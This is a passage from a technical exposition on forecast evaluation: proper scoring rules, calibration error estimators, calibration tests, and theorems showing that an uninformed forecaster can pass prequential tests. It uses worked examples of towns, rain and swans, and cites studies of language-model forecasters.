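| Storyteller | 0.20 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
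| Sign-reader | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Mechanism | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Overconfident mechanism | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The overconfident forecaster knows the right cause, and so discriminates as well as the mechanism forecaster, but still scores worse than someone who says 0.3 everywhere. The penalty for saying 0.9 where only half the towns have outbreaks is twice the gain from discrimination.

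The sign-reader and the mechanism forecaster get identical scores under any scoring rule, because a score depends only on forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and Resin adopt this restriction deliberately, following Dawid's principle that a tester should judge forecasts without considering how the forecaster produced them.

Their version of the split also works for forecasts of averages and quantiles. They applied it to two models that ecologists had used to predict butterfly numbers. The better model had a mean squared error of 0.224, against 0.263 for the simpler one. Its miscalibration was slightly higher (0.033 against 0.031), so the improvement came entirely from discrimination, which rose from 0.461 to 0.502.

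The uncertainty term makes comparing scores from different sets of questions misleading. If only 5% of towns had outbreaks, someone who gave every town a 5% chance would score 0.0475, far better than the mechanism forecaster's 0.17. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by a Metaculus employee, considers an imaginary oracle with a Brier score of 0.085. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would expect that score if each question's probability were about 9.4% or 90.6%, so the oracle may have had easy questions.

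Forecasters often deal with this by reporting skill, the improvement over a baseline divided by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. Murphy showed that, for ratios based on the Brier score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

### Why not reward calibration alone?

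In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued against rewarding forecasters only for low miscalibration. He pointed out that a calibration score is improper over a finite record. It can reward a forecaster for ignoring relevant evidence and reporting the frequency in a larger group, which is easier to predict.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes that an outbreak has probability 0.9 in one town and 0.1 in another, independently. If the forecaster reports these numbers, each town forms its own group, with an outbreak frequency of 0 or 1, and the expected miscalibration is 0.09. Now suppose the forecaster hides the difference between the towns by reporting 0.5 for both. There is an 82% chance that exactly one town has an outbreak, in which case the frequency is 0.5 and the miscalibration is 0. Otherwise the miscalibration is 0.25, so its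 expected value is 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045, half the value for the honest report.

The Brier score removes this incentive because it also penalizes the loss of discrimination. The honest forecaster expects a score of 0.09, while the one who says 0.5 twice is certain to get 0.25.

The same thing happens with 200 towns if outbreaks vary by chance. The mechanism forecaster's expected miscalibration is then 0.0017, but saying 0.3 for every town would reduce it to 0.00085. With more towns, both numbers shrink towards zero, and so does the advantage of misreporting. But with that many towns, a calibration score gives no reason to prefer the mechanism forecaster to the base-rate forecaster. Significance tests help judge whether a particular amount of miscalibration is more than bad luck.

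Seidenfeld also objected that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must already be certain, or almost certain, of being calibrated in the long run. Two such forecasters can disagree about everything and both be sure of this, so aiming for calibration gives neither a reason to adopt the other's opinion.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes a measure with a similar weakness, which the paper acknowledges. A forecaster who believes their own probabilities expects an average Brier score equal to the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Comparing this with the actual score can reveal overconfidence. But a forecaster who always says 50% expects 0.25 and always gets 0.25, so the two scores match even if the forecaster knows nothing about the events.

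### Does the choice of proper score matter?

Different proper scores reflect different decisions, so a guarantee that holds for the Brier score might fail for another. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025) investigated this for all bounded proper scores, which limit how much a single forecast can lose. The log score has no such limit, so it is not included.

Every proper score has its own measure of miscalibration. For a bounded proper score, that measure is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier score's measure. So if a forecaster's miscalibration shrinks to zero on the Brier score, it also shrinks to zero on every other bounded proper score.

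Suppose a weather service says 5% on days when it actually rains 20% of the time, and someone loses 0.9 by being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 0.1 by carrying one on a dry day. Trusting the forecast, that person leaves the umbrella at home and loses an average of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 a day. Always carrying it on those days would have lost only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The difference of 0.10 is the person's regret. Foster and Hart show that this kind of regret is exactly the miscalibration on the score that matches the decision. If forecasts are calibrated, nobody with bounded gains and losses could have done better in the long run by treating a forecast as a different number.

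A rival can beat the overconfident mechanism forecaster by replacing each forecast with the past frequency of outbreaks after that forecast. The rival soon learns to say about 0.5 whenever the original forecast is 0.9, and its Brier score approaches 0.17, compared with the original forecaster's 0.25. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", which means scoring at least as well as the original forecaster would after perfect recalibration.

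But a forecaster can calibeat another on the Brier score without doing so on a different proper score. Foster and Hart give an example with ten events, five of which happen. Forecaster B says 20% five times and 80% five times. Forecaster C says 50% six times, 0% twice and 100% twice. Both are perfectly calibrated. C has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but B is slightly better on the spherical score, another bounded proper score (0.1754 against 0.1757). Both results hold however many times the pattern repeats.

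Which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. Someone who acts when the forecast is above 10% would act on all of B's forecasts, and five of those would be false alarms. Following C instead would avoid two of the false alarms, because C gave those events a 0% chance. Someone who acts when the forecast is above 50% would make two mistakes in ten by following B and three by following C.

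## How is calibration tested on a finite record?

The example of the 200 towns left out chance, so the calibrated forecasters' probabilities matched the frequencies exactly. In a real record they almost never do. Suppose a forecaster gave 100 events a 90% chance each and 85 happened, then gave another 100 a 20% chance each and 26 happened. The forecasts were too extreme by 5 points in the first group and 6 in the second, and a tester has to decide whether chance alone could plausibly explain those gaps.

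Testers usually start with a reliability diagram, which plots how often events happened against the forecast probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. This record has one point slightly above it, at a forecast of 0.2, and one slightly below it, at 0.9, the typical pattern of overconfidence. If the forecasts take many values, the tester first sorts them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one point for each bin.

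### How far luck can move a point

If *n* independent events each have probability *p*, the fraction that happens has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 30 forecasts near 0.5, this is 0.091. The average gap between the fraction and the forecast is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be off by about 7 percentage points on average.

Smaller bins give noisier estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three language models on resolved Metaculus questions, and Claude's calibration curve spikes between 0.5 and 0.6. That bin held three questions, and all three events happened. Three events with a probability of 0.55 each would all happen about one time in six, so the paper rightly attributes the spike to the small sample.

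A tester can work out in advance how many forecasts are necessary. To tell a true rate *p*₁ from a stated probability *p*₀, the number is roughly

*n* = [ (1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which is its chance of detecting a real error. If a forecaster says 0.7 and the true rate is 0.6, *n* is about 170. With only 30 forecasts, the chance of detecting this error is about 18%. Halving the error to 5 points raises *n* to about 680, and distinguishing a true rate of 2% from a stated 1% takes around 1,000 forecasts. These forecasts must all have the same stated probability, so someone who spreads 170 forecasts evenly over ten probabilities has only 17 at each.

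### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which studies language models as forecasters, uses the standard formula:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ|.

Here *n*ₖ is the number of forecasts in bin *k*, *N* is the total, *o*ₖ is the frequency of the event in the bin and *p*ₖ is the average forecast. The record above has an ECE of 0.055, the average of 0.05 and 0.06. The storyteller in the 200 towns has an ECE of 0.4.

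An ECE of 0.055 may partly reflect chance, because the formula counts every gap as positive, so bad luck in one bin can't cancel bad luck in another. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same 200 forecasts would have an average ECE of about 0.028. With ten bins of 30 forecasts each, the average would be about 0.058, and with ten bins of 300, still about 0.018. Comparing the ECEs of two forecasters therefore favours the one with the longer record.

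Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. It was smaller when bins held equal numbers of forecasts than when they had equal width, and estimating the bias in each bin and subtracting it also helped. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by learning how to correct the forecasts on one part of the record and measuring how much the correction helps on another. A correction that has only learned noise won't help on the second part, so noise can lower the estimate but can't inflate it.

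Another precaution is to use several estimators of calibration error. *CHAIN* (2026) tests a new method of forecasting with language models against asking the models directly. The new method had a lower average calibration error on all four estimators used, so the choice of estimator probably doesn't explain the result.

### Choosing the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Sorting the same forecasts into 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced very different reliability diagrams.

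Gopalan and Hu give an even more extreme example. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 50.1% before every wet day and 49.9% before every dry one. With two bins, divided at 50%, all the wet days fall in one bin and all the dry days in the other, so the ECE is 0.499. With three bins, every forecast falls in the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP, which lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that events don't become less frequent as the forecast rises. The tester sorts the cases by forecast and looks for places where the frequency falls from one case or group to the next. Merging those neighbours and repeating until no falls remain is called isotonic regression. Here is a small example, where 1 means that the event happened:

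| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged frequency | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The event forecast at 0.2 happened and the next two did not, so those three cases form a group with a frequency of 1/3. The cases at 0.6 and 0.7 merge for the same reason. Anyone who applies the method to this record gets the same groups.

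CORP measures miscalibration by how much the score improves when the merged frequencies replace the forecasts. In the example the Brier score falls from 0.200 to 0.146, so the miscalibration is 0.054. With eight cases this could easily be luck, since isotonic regression also fits noise. The method would also hide a real dip, such as 80% forecasts coming true less often than 60% forecasts.

The tester can add consistency bands to the diagram to show how much apparent miscalibration luck could explain. To make the bands, the tester simulates outcomes many times, using the forecasts as the true probabilities, and redraws the diagram each time. A 90% band covers the middle 90% of the simulated results at each forecast. Even if the forecaster is calibrated, a diagram with ten separate points will have at least one outside its band about 65% of the time. A formal test avoids this problem by testing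 the whole record at once.

### Spiegelhalter's test and its blind spot

In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter built a test on the gap between a forecaster's actual Brier score and the expected one, the average of *p*(1 − *p*). *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) derives it by splitting each squared error:

(*p* − *y*)² = (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) + *p*(1 − *p*).

If the forecasts are calibrated, the first term on the right averages zero. Adding it up over the record and dividing by its standard deviation gives

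*z* = Σ (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √( Σ (1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*) ).

For a calibrated forecaster with a long record, *z* falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

In the record of 200 forecasts, the 90% group had 5 events too few and the 20% group had 6 too many. The numerator is (−5)(−0.8) + (6)(0.6) = 7.6 and the denominator is 3.39, so *z* = 2.24. A calibrated forecaster would get a value this far from zero about 2.5% of the time. Neither group alone would have exceeded the 1.96 threshold, but together they give fairly good evidence of overconfidence.

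Suppose that only 14 of the events in the 20% group had happened, instead of 26. The forecasts would then be too high in both groups, by 5 and 6 points, but the two terms would be 4.0 and −3.6. These nearly cancel, so *z* would be only 0.12. The test is good at detecting forecasts that are too extreme or too close to 50%, but it can miss forecasts that are too high everywhere. Forecasts of exactly 50% add nothing to *z*, because 1 − 2*p* is then zero.

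The older Hosmer–Lemeshow test squares the gap in each bin before adding, so gaps can't cancel. It gives a p-value of 0.08 for both versions of the record, meaning that a calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly 8% of the time. But the p-value depends on the choice of bins. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. Different reasonable bins gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have reached either verdict by choosing the bins.

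Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, compared more than twenty tests on simulated data. Several rejected correct models far too often, and others had little power. They also describe a simple check that separates the two kinds of error in the record above. It fits the equation

logit(true probability) = *α* + *β* logit(*p*),

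where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Calibrated forecasts give *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. A negative *α* means that the forecasts are too high overall, and a *β* below 1 means that they are too extreme. More flexible versions replace the straight line with a curve.

A forecaster may pass these tests only because the record is too short to reveal an error. With a very long record, the tests reject almost every forecaster, including those whose errors are too small to affect any decision. A tester should therefore report the size of the miscalibration along with the test result.

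### The predicted world and the real world

Gopalan and Hu describe calibration as a comparison between two worlds. In the real world, each forecast comes with the outcome that occurred. In the predicted world, each forecast comes with an outcome drawn at random with the stated probability. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if pairs of forecasts and outcomes have the same distribution in both worlds.

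Suppose someone sees one forecast and its outcome and has to guess whether they came from the real world or the predicted one, when both are equally likely. The best possible guesser is right with probability 1/2 + ECE/2. The overconfident mechanism forecaster, who said 0.9 for contaminated towns where only half had outbreaks, has an ECE of 0.2. The best guesser answers "predicted" when a forecast of 0.9 comes with an outbreak and "real" when it doesn't, and can only guess at random when the forecast is 0.1. These guesses are right 60% of the time.

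When the forecasts are 49.9% and 50.1%, a guesser can easily separate the two worlds, but only by treating two almost identical numbers in opposite ways. Smooth calibration error allows only guessing rules that change gradually with the forecast, so it gives these forecasts an error close to zero. CORP doesn't remove this sensitivity to tiny differences, because it would still put the wet and dry days in separate groups.

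A related measure, the distance to calibration, is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the rain forecasts it is 0.001, because saying 50% every day would be enough. Smooth calibration error approximates this distance, but no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can determine it exactly. Suppose events happen half the time both after forecasts of 40% and after forecasts of 60%. This record could have either of two explanations. In one, the only way to fix the forecasts is to say 50% every time, an average change of 0.1. In the other, a few badly misjudged cases distort both groups, and moving just those cases to 50% would fix everything, with an average change below 0.02.

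### Forecasts of quantities

The standard tool for testing forecasts of a whole distribution is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome no higher than the actual one. If a health officer gives a 90% chance to 400 cases or fewer, and exactly 400 people fall ill, the PIT is 0.9. A calibrated forecaster's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts.

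Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe how to read a histogram of these values. A U shape means the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are too high or too low. For example, if the forecasts are bell curves with half the true variance, about 24% of outcomes will fall in the outer tenth of the forecast distribution (5% in each tail), where only 10% should.

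A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient. Gneiting and Resin construct an example with three possible outcomes, which could be a low, medium or high number of cases. The forecaster gives each of these three forecasts equally often:

| Forecast (low, medium, high) | What actually happens |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

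The errors cancel across the rows, so the PIT histogram is perfectly flat. But medium numbers occur 80% of the time when the forecaster gives them a 50% chance. Auto-calibration, a stricter standard, requires that whenever the forecaster gives a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution.

When a forecast covers several quantities at once, such as inflation and growth, checking each separately ignores how they move together. The PIT of a joint forecast generally isn't spread evenly either, even if the forecast is perfect. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2023) instead uses a proper score to reduce each joint forecast and its outcome to a single number. The tester then compares this score with the score expected if the forecast is right, as Spiegelhalter's test does for the Brier score. In the paper's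 example, a forecaster gives two quantities half their true variance. This overconfidence makes the log score worse than the forecaster should expect by 1 on average.

### Checking while the record grows

The tests described so far assume that the tester fixes the length of the record in advance. Someone who applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first rejection, will reject a calibrated forecaster about 19% of the time. But testing only at the end can miss errors that cancel out over time. Arnold and colleagues point out that a weather forecast could be too high for half a year and too low for the other half, and still appear calibrated over the full year.

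E-values allow continuous checking by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with £1 and, before each outcome, chooses a probability *q* to bet on against the forecast *p*. The money is multiplied by *q*/*p* if the event happens and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. If the forecast is right, the expected multiplier is

*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1,

so no strategy makes money on average. The chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. The tester can therefore reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as it does.

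If a forecaster keeps saying 0.7 when the true rate is 0.6, a tester who bets on 0.6 needs about 140 forecasts on average to reach £20. In practice, the tester has to estimate the true rate from earlier outcomes, so reaching £20 takes longer. Henzi and colleagues estimate it with isotonic regression, and their test had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in simulations.

### Calibration within groups

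A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about recognisable kinds of cases. The base-rate forecaster's probabilities, for example, are right on average but far too low for towns with cloudy water. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. If towns with cloudy water are one of those groups, the base-rate forecaster fails and the sign-reader passes.

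Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, found this problem in Chronos-2, a widely used forecasting model. They applied it to sales at a chain of stores and tested its quantiles with bets like those above. Tests that ignored the circumstances rarely rejected its forecasts near the middle of the distribution, but tests that accounted for promotions and Saturdays found clear miscalibration. An auditor without the promotion calendar could run a valid test for years and not detect the miscalibration.

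Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a test at the 5% level for each, a calibrated forecaster fails at least one test about 64% of the time. Each group needs enough forecasts for its own test. Apart from testing calibration, comparing groups from different environments can provide some evidence about causes.

### Outcomes that share a cause

Most of these calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. Suppose 20 towns lie on one river, and all of them will have an outbreak if it floods and none will otherwise. If the chance of a flood is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% for each town is exactly right. But after a single flood, a test that assumes independence would calculate the chance of 20 outbreaks as 1 in 10²⁰ and reject the forecaster's probabilities with near certainty.

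In less extreme cases, a standard approximation gives the number of independent forecasts that a record is worth. If *n* forecasts come in groups of *m*, and outcomes in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 170 forecasts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size is 170/5.5, or about 31. A test on this record would therefore detect the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 only about 18% of the time, as with 30 independent forecasts, although 170 independent forecasts would be enough to tell the two apart.

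One remedy is to estimate uncertainty from whole groups. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* has several answers from a model to each question, so it repeatedly draws random samples of questions and keeps each question's answers together. Another remedy is to get one forecast for the shared cause, the flood, and others for outbreaks with and without it. Repeated updates to one forecast pose a similar problem, since 52 weekly forecasts of an election have only one outcome. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, propose a test for such sequences, based on the fact that a calibrated forecaster's revisions should have no predictable direction.

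### The choice of questions

The same forecast can look perfect or terrible depending on which questions the tester asks. Suppose a forecaster thinks that every number of cases from 1 to 100 is equally likely, and there turn out to be 70. One tester asks whether there will be more than 1 case, more than 2, and so on up to 99. Every event with a forecast above 30% happens and none of the others do, so the reliability diagram looks terrible. Another tester asks whether the last digit will be 0, whether it will be 1, and so on up to 9. The forecaster gives each event a 10% chance, and exactly one of the ten happens. The result would be the same for any number of cases, so the forecaster can't fail this test.

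Selecting questions by their true probability is also misleading. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds, where the true probabilities are available. On 750 questions with mid-range probabilities, every model's forecasts were too low on average, and every model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. On the full set of 1,100 yes-or-no questions, nine models scored better than the constant forecast.

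The 200 towns show why such a selection can't measure calibration. The base-rate forecaster is calibrated, but its forecasts would look 20 points too low if the tester kept only the towns with a true probability of 0.5, and 20 points too high if the tester kept only the rest. Calibration concerns how often events happen when a given probability is forecast, so the tester has to group cases by forecast. Selecting by outcome is even worse. If someone writes questions by searching old news for surprising events that happened, even an excellent forecaster will seem to have underestimated the probability of every one.

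Testers can prevent much of this by fixing the questions, the groups and the test before any outcome is known. They also need to stop forecasters from choosing which questions to answer, because a forecaster who knows how the test works can exploit the same weaknesses on purpose.

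## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a calibration test?

A forecaster who has no idea what produces the outcomes can still get close to perfect calibration on any sequence of them, provided the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast and can choose forecasts partly at random. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the events.

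### What a coherent forecaster expects

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considered a coherent weather forecaster who learns each day whether it rained before forecasting the next day. A tester chooses a set of days, deciding whether to include each one before seeing its weather. The set might be all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a wet day. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, as the set grows, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain will shrink to zero. So an expert who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly be calibrated in the long run.

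The theorem implies that a coherent forecaster must attribute any record of miscalibration to bad luck, however long it is. This awkward consequence underlies Seidenfeld's objection to aiming for calibration. Suppose that every day a forecaster names a temperature that they give the next day a 50% chance of exceeding, and that for years 80% of days exceed it. Each 50% already takes the whole past record into account, so adjusting the forecasts to fit the record would be incoherent. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster has that much faith in their own calibration.

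The theorem depends on forecasters learning the outcomes as they go. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without this feedback, forecasters who regard events as interchangeable expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

Feedback also makes calibration easy when the weather is steady. Dawid describes a forecaster who, after *r* wet days out of *n*, announces a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the frequency of rain settles down, the forecasts settle at the same value, so they are calibrated. They are calibrated even if wet and dry days strictly alternate, although a tester who looked only at the days after rain would find them all dry.

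### Defeating a predictable forecaster

No fixed forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Forecasts with the same value all miss in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel, and the expected calibration error never falls below 0.5. Oakes (1985) proved that no set of starting beliefs can make a coherent forecaster calibrated on every sequence.

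In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomise, for example by tossing a coin to choose between 40% and 60%. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole history. Under the usual assumption, described by Gupta and Ramdas in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), only the random choice stays hidden. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can make the calibration error as small as they like, whatever the opponent does. Several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first version.

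### The minimax proof

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that Hart found in 1995. The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who controls the weather. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may use only certain forecasts, such as 5%, 15%, 25%, up to 95%.

1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each day the forecaster works out the probability of rain and announces the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 5 percentage points to the calibration error, and if the game is long enough, luck adds at most another 5 on average.
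2. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply with an expected error of at most 10 points.
3. The game has a finite number of days and choices, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. If a player can secure a certain result against each of the opponent's strategies when they know which one they face, then a single randomised strategy secures that result against all of them.
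4. The forecaster can use this single strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

Step 3 looks like a mistake in logic. Hart compares it to concluding that someone is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. But randomising makes the step valid, as the game of matching pennies shows. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins if the coins match. If the first player knows how often the second shows heads, they can win at least half the time by showing the side the second shows more often. They can also win half the time on average by tossing their coin, without knowing anything about the second player.

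The proof also shows how many days are enough to reach a given accuracy. With *N* allowed forecasts and *T* days, rounding adds at most 1/(2*N*) to the expected error and luck adds at most ½√(*N*/*T*). If *T* is *N*³, the total is at most 1/*N*. So 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 10 points, and a million days are enough for at most 1 point.

Hart proves that a strategy exists but doesn't identify one. Pomatto gives an explicit strategy in *Calibration and Approachability* for a forecaster who only ever forecasts a 25% or 75% chance of rain. The tester is lenient and requires only that it rain on at most half of the days forecast at 25% and at least half of those forecast at 75%.

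Suppose that after 100 days it has rained on 24 of the 40 days with a 25% forecast, which is 4 too many, and on 24 of the 60 days with a 75% forecast, which is 6 too few. The forecaster chooses each forecast with a probability proportional to the *other* one's error, so 25% gets a probability of 0.6 and 75% gets 0.4. If it rains, the error of 4 has a 0.6 chance of growing to 4.5, and the error of 6 has a 0.4 chance of shrinking to 5.5. The sum of the squared errors therefore changes on average by

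0.6 × (4.5² − 4²) + 0.4 × (5.5² − 6²) = 0.25.

If it stays dry, the average change is also 0.25. The opponent can't do any better, so after *T* days the expected sum is at most *T*/4, and the errors are typically no more than about √*T*/2 days. For a record of 10,000 days, that is 50 days, or 0.5%. A similar method works for a finer set of forecasts.

Passing is even easier under continuous calibration, a weaker standard that lets errors cancel out between almost identical forecasts. Foster and Hart (2022) note in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can meet this standard without randomising.

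### Stricter tests of the same kind

A harder test doesn't solve the problem if it uses the same information as the calibration test. Tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made along the way are called prequential. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes Sandroni's 2003 proof that someone who knows nothing can pass such tests nearly as often as a true expert. Suppose a test of fixed length passes a true expert with 95% probability, whatever process generates the data. Then someone who knows nothing has a strategy that passes with a probability as close to 95% as they like, on any sequence of outcomes.

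The proof again uses a minimax theorem: because someone who knew the process could pass by forecasting honestly, one randomised strategy must pass against every process. Vovk and Glenn Shafer extended the calibration result to tests in which a sceptic bets against the forecasts, as in tests with e-values. A forecaster who knows the sceptic's betting strategy can choose forecasts that keep the sceptic from getting rich.

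An example from Pomatto's lectures shows how a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test. A tester sets a benchmark of 50% every day for ten days, and passes anyone who gives the actual ten-day sequence a higher probability than the benchmark does. There are 1,024 possible sequences, each with a benchmark probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster picks one at random, gives it a probability of zero and gives each of the others 1/1,023. The forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The other sequences get a probability only about 0.1% higher than the benchmark's, but any higher probability is enough to pass.

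Telling the tester more about the process may not help either. Sandroni and Shmaya consider sequences whose order carries no information, like the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Even if everyone knows the data are of this kind, an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite prequential test that a true expert is likely to pass. If the process can be anything, the same is true of infinite prequential tests. They construct a prequential test that works, but it needs both the assumption about order and an infinite record.

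These strategies depend on knowing the test. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, point out that no single strategy can pass every prequential test that true experts pass, so keeping the test secret gives a tester some protection. Drawing the test at random from a known list is not enough, because a forecaster who knows the odds can prepare for the whole list. They also mention a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass, but only with a great deal of computation.

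### Asking for a whole theory

Olszewski and Sandroni's own solution is to require the forecaster to state, before seeing any data, the probability of the next outcome after every possible history, including those that never happen. Ten days of rain forecasts would require 1,023 probabilities, instead of the ten that a prequential test would use. Thirty days would require more than a billion, so in practice the forecaster would have to supply a formula or a program.

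Pomatto explains the idea with swans. A forecaster states a theory about the colours of a series of swans, and the tester considers the surprise that the first *n* swans are white but a black one turns up later. Under any theory, the probability of this surprise shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The tester picks an *n* for which this probability is less than 1%, and rejects the theory if the surprise happens. A true expert therefore fails less than 1% of the time.

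If the theory gives each swan a 50% chance of being white, *n* is 7. If it gives each swan a 99% chance, *n* is 459. A forecaster who chooses at random between these theories is certain to fail if 459 white swans appear and then a black one. Adding more theories only lengthens the run of white swans needed. A prequential test can't replace this one, because *n* depends on the probability that every swan is white, which depends on what the forecaster would have said if the black swan had never appeared.

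The test guarantees only that an ignorant forecaster will fail on some sequences of outcomes. These sequences form a large set in a topological sense, but the probability that any of them occurs may be very low. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

### Comparing forecasters

Cross-calibration, which Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed, tests several forecasters together. As *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) explains, it checks how often events happen after each *combination* of forecasts. In the 200 towns, for example, the base-rate forecaster passes an ordinary calibration test but fails cross-calibration, because outbreaks happen in half of the towns where the base-rate forecast is 0.3 and the sign-reader's is 0.5.

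A forecaster who knows the true process will pass a long enough cross-calibration test, whatever the other forecasters do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes. Without an informed forecaster, this guarantee no longer holds.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky's test scores two forecasters in proportion to the probability each gave to the full sequence of outcomes so far, with the two scores adding up to 1. It is essentially the only test that treats both forecasters alike and meets two other fairness conditions. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. After ten days, five of them rainy, the first forecaster's score is about 0.99. Both forecasters are wrong, so the test identifies the better one without showing that either is an expert.

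Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein studied a similar comparison of two forecasters, one of whom knows the truth. Either the test identifies the informed forecaster, or the other forecaster's forecasts are close to the informed ones. The other forecaster could get close by copying, as someone might copy a market price.

### Contracts that only experts accept

A tester could instead offer terms that an ignorant forecaster would refuse. In Olszewski and Sandroni's version, the forecaster gets a reward for stating a theory and pays a larger penalty if the test rejects it. Suppose the reward is £10, the penalty is £100, and the test rejects a true expert 1% of the time. An expert then expects to gain £9. An ignorant forecaster who judges the offer by its worst case will refuse it if nobody can manipulate the test, because they could face an almost certain loss of £90. They would accept if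 it were a calibration test, because they know a strategy that nearly always passes. A less cautious ignorant forecaster might accept with either test.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can find things out, rather than someone who already knows the probabilities. Its contract pays the expert a fixed sum for naming the least likely outcome and penalizes the expert if that outcome happens. The paper's example has two outcomes and two possible models, each giving a different outcome a 75% chance. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right model 75% of the time.

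Someone who thinks both models equally likely has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. The pilot study reduces that chance to 37.5%. Suppose the study costs £5, the penalty is £100 and the fixed payment is £45. An expert who runs the study gains £2.50 on average, whatever they believed beforehand. A charlatan who thinks the models equally likely expects to lose £5 and refuses, but a charlatan convinced that one model is right expects to gain £20 and accepts, even if the conviction has no basis.

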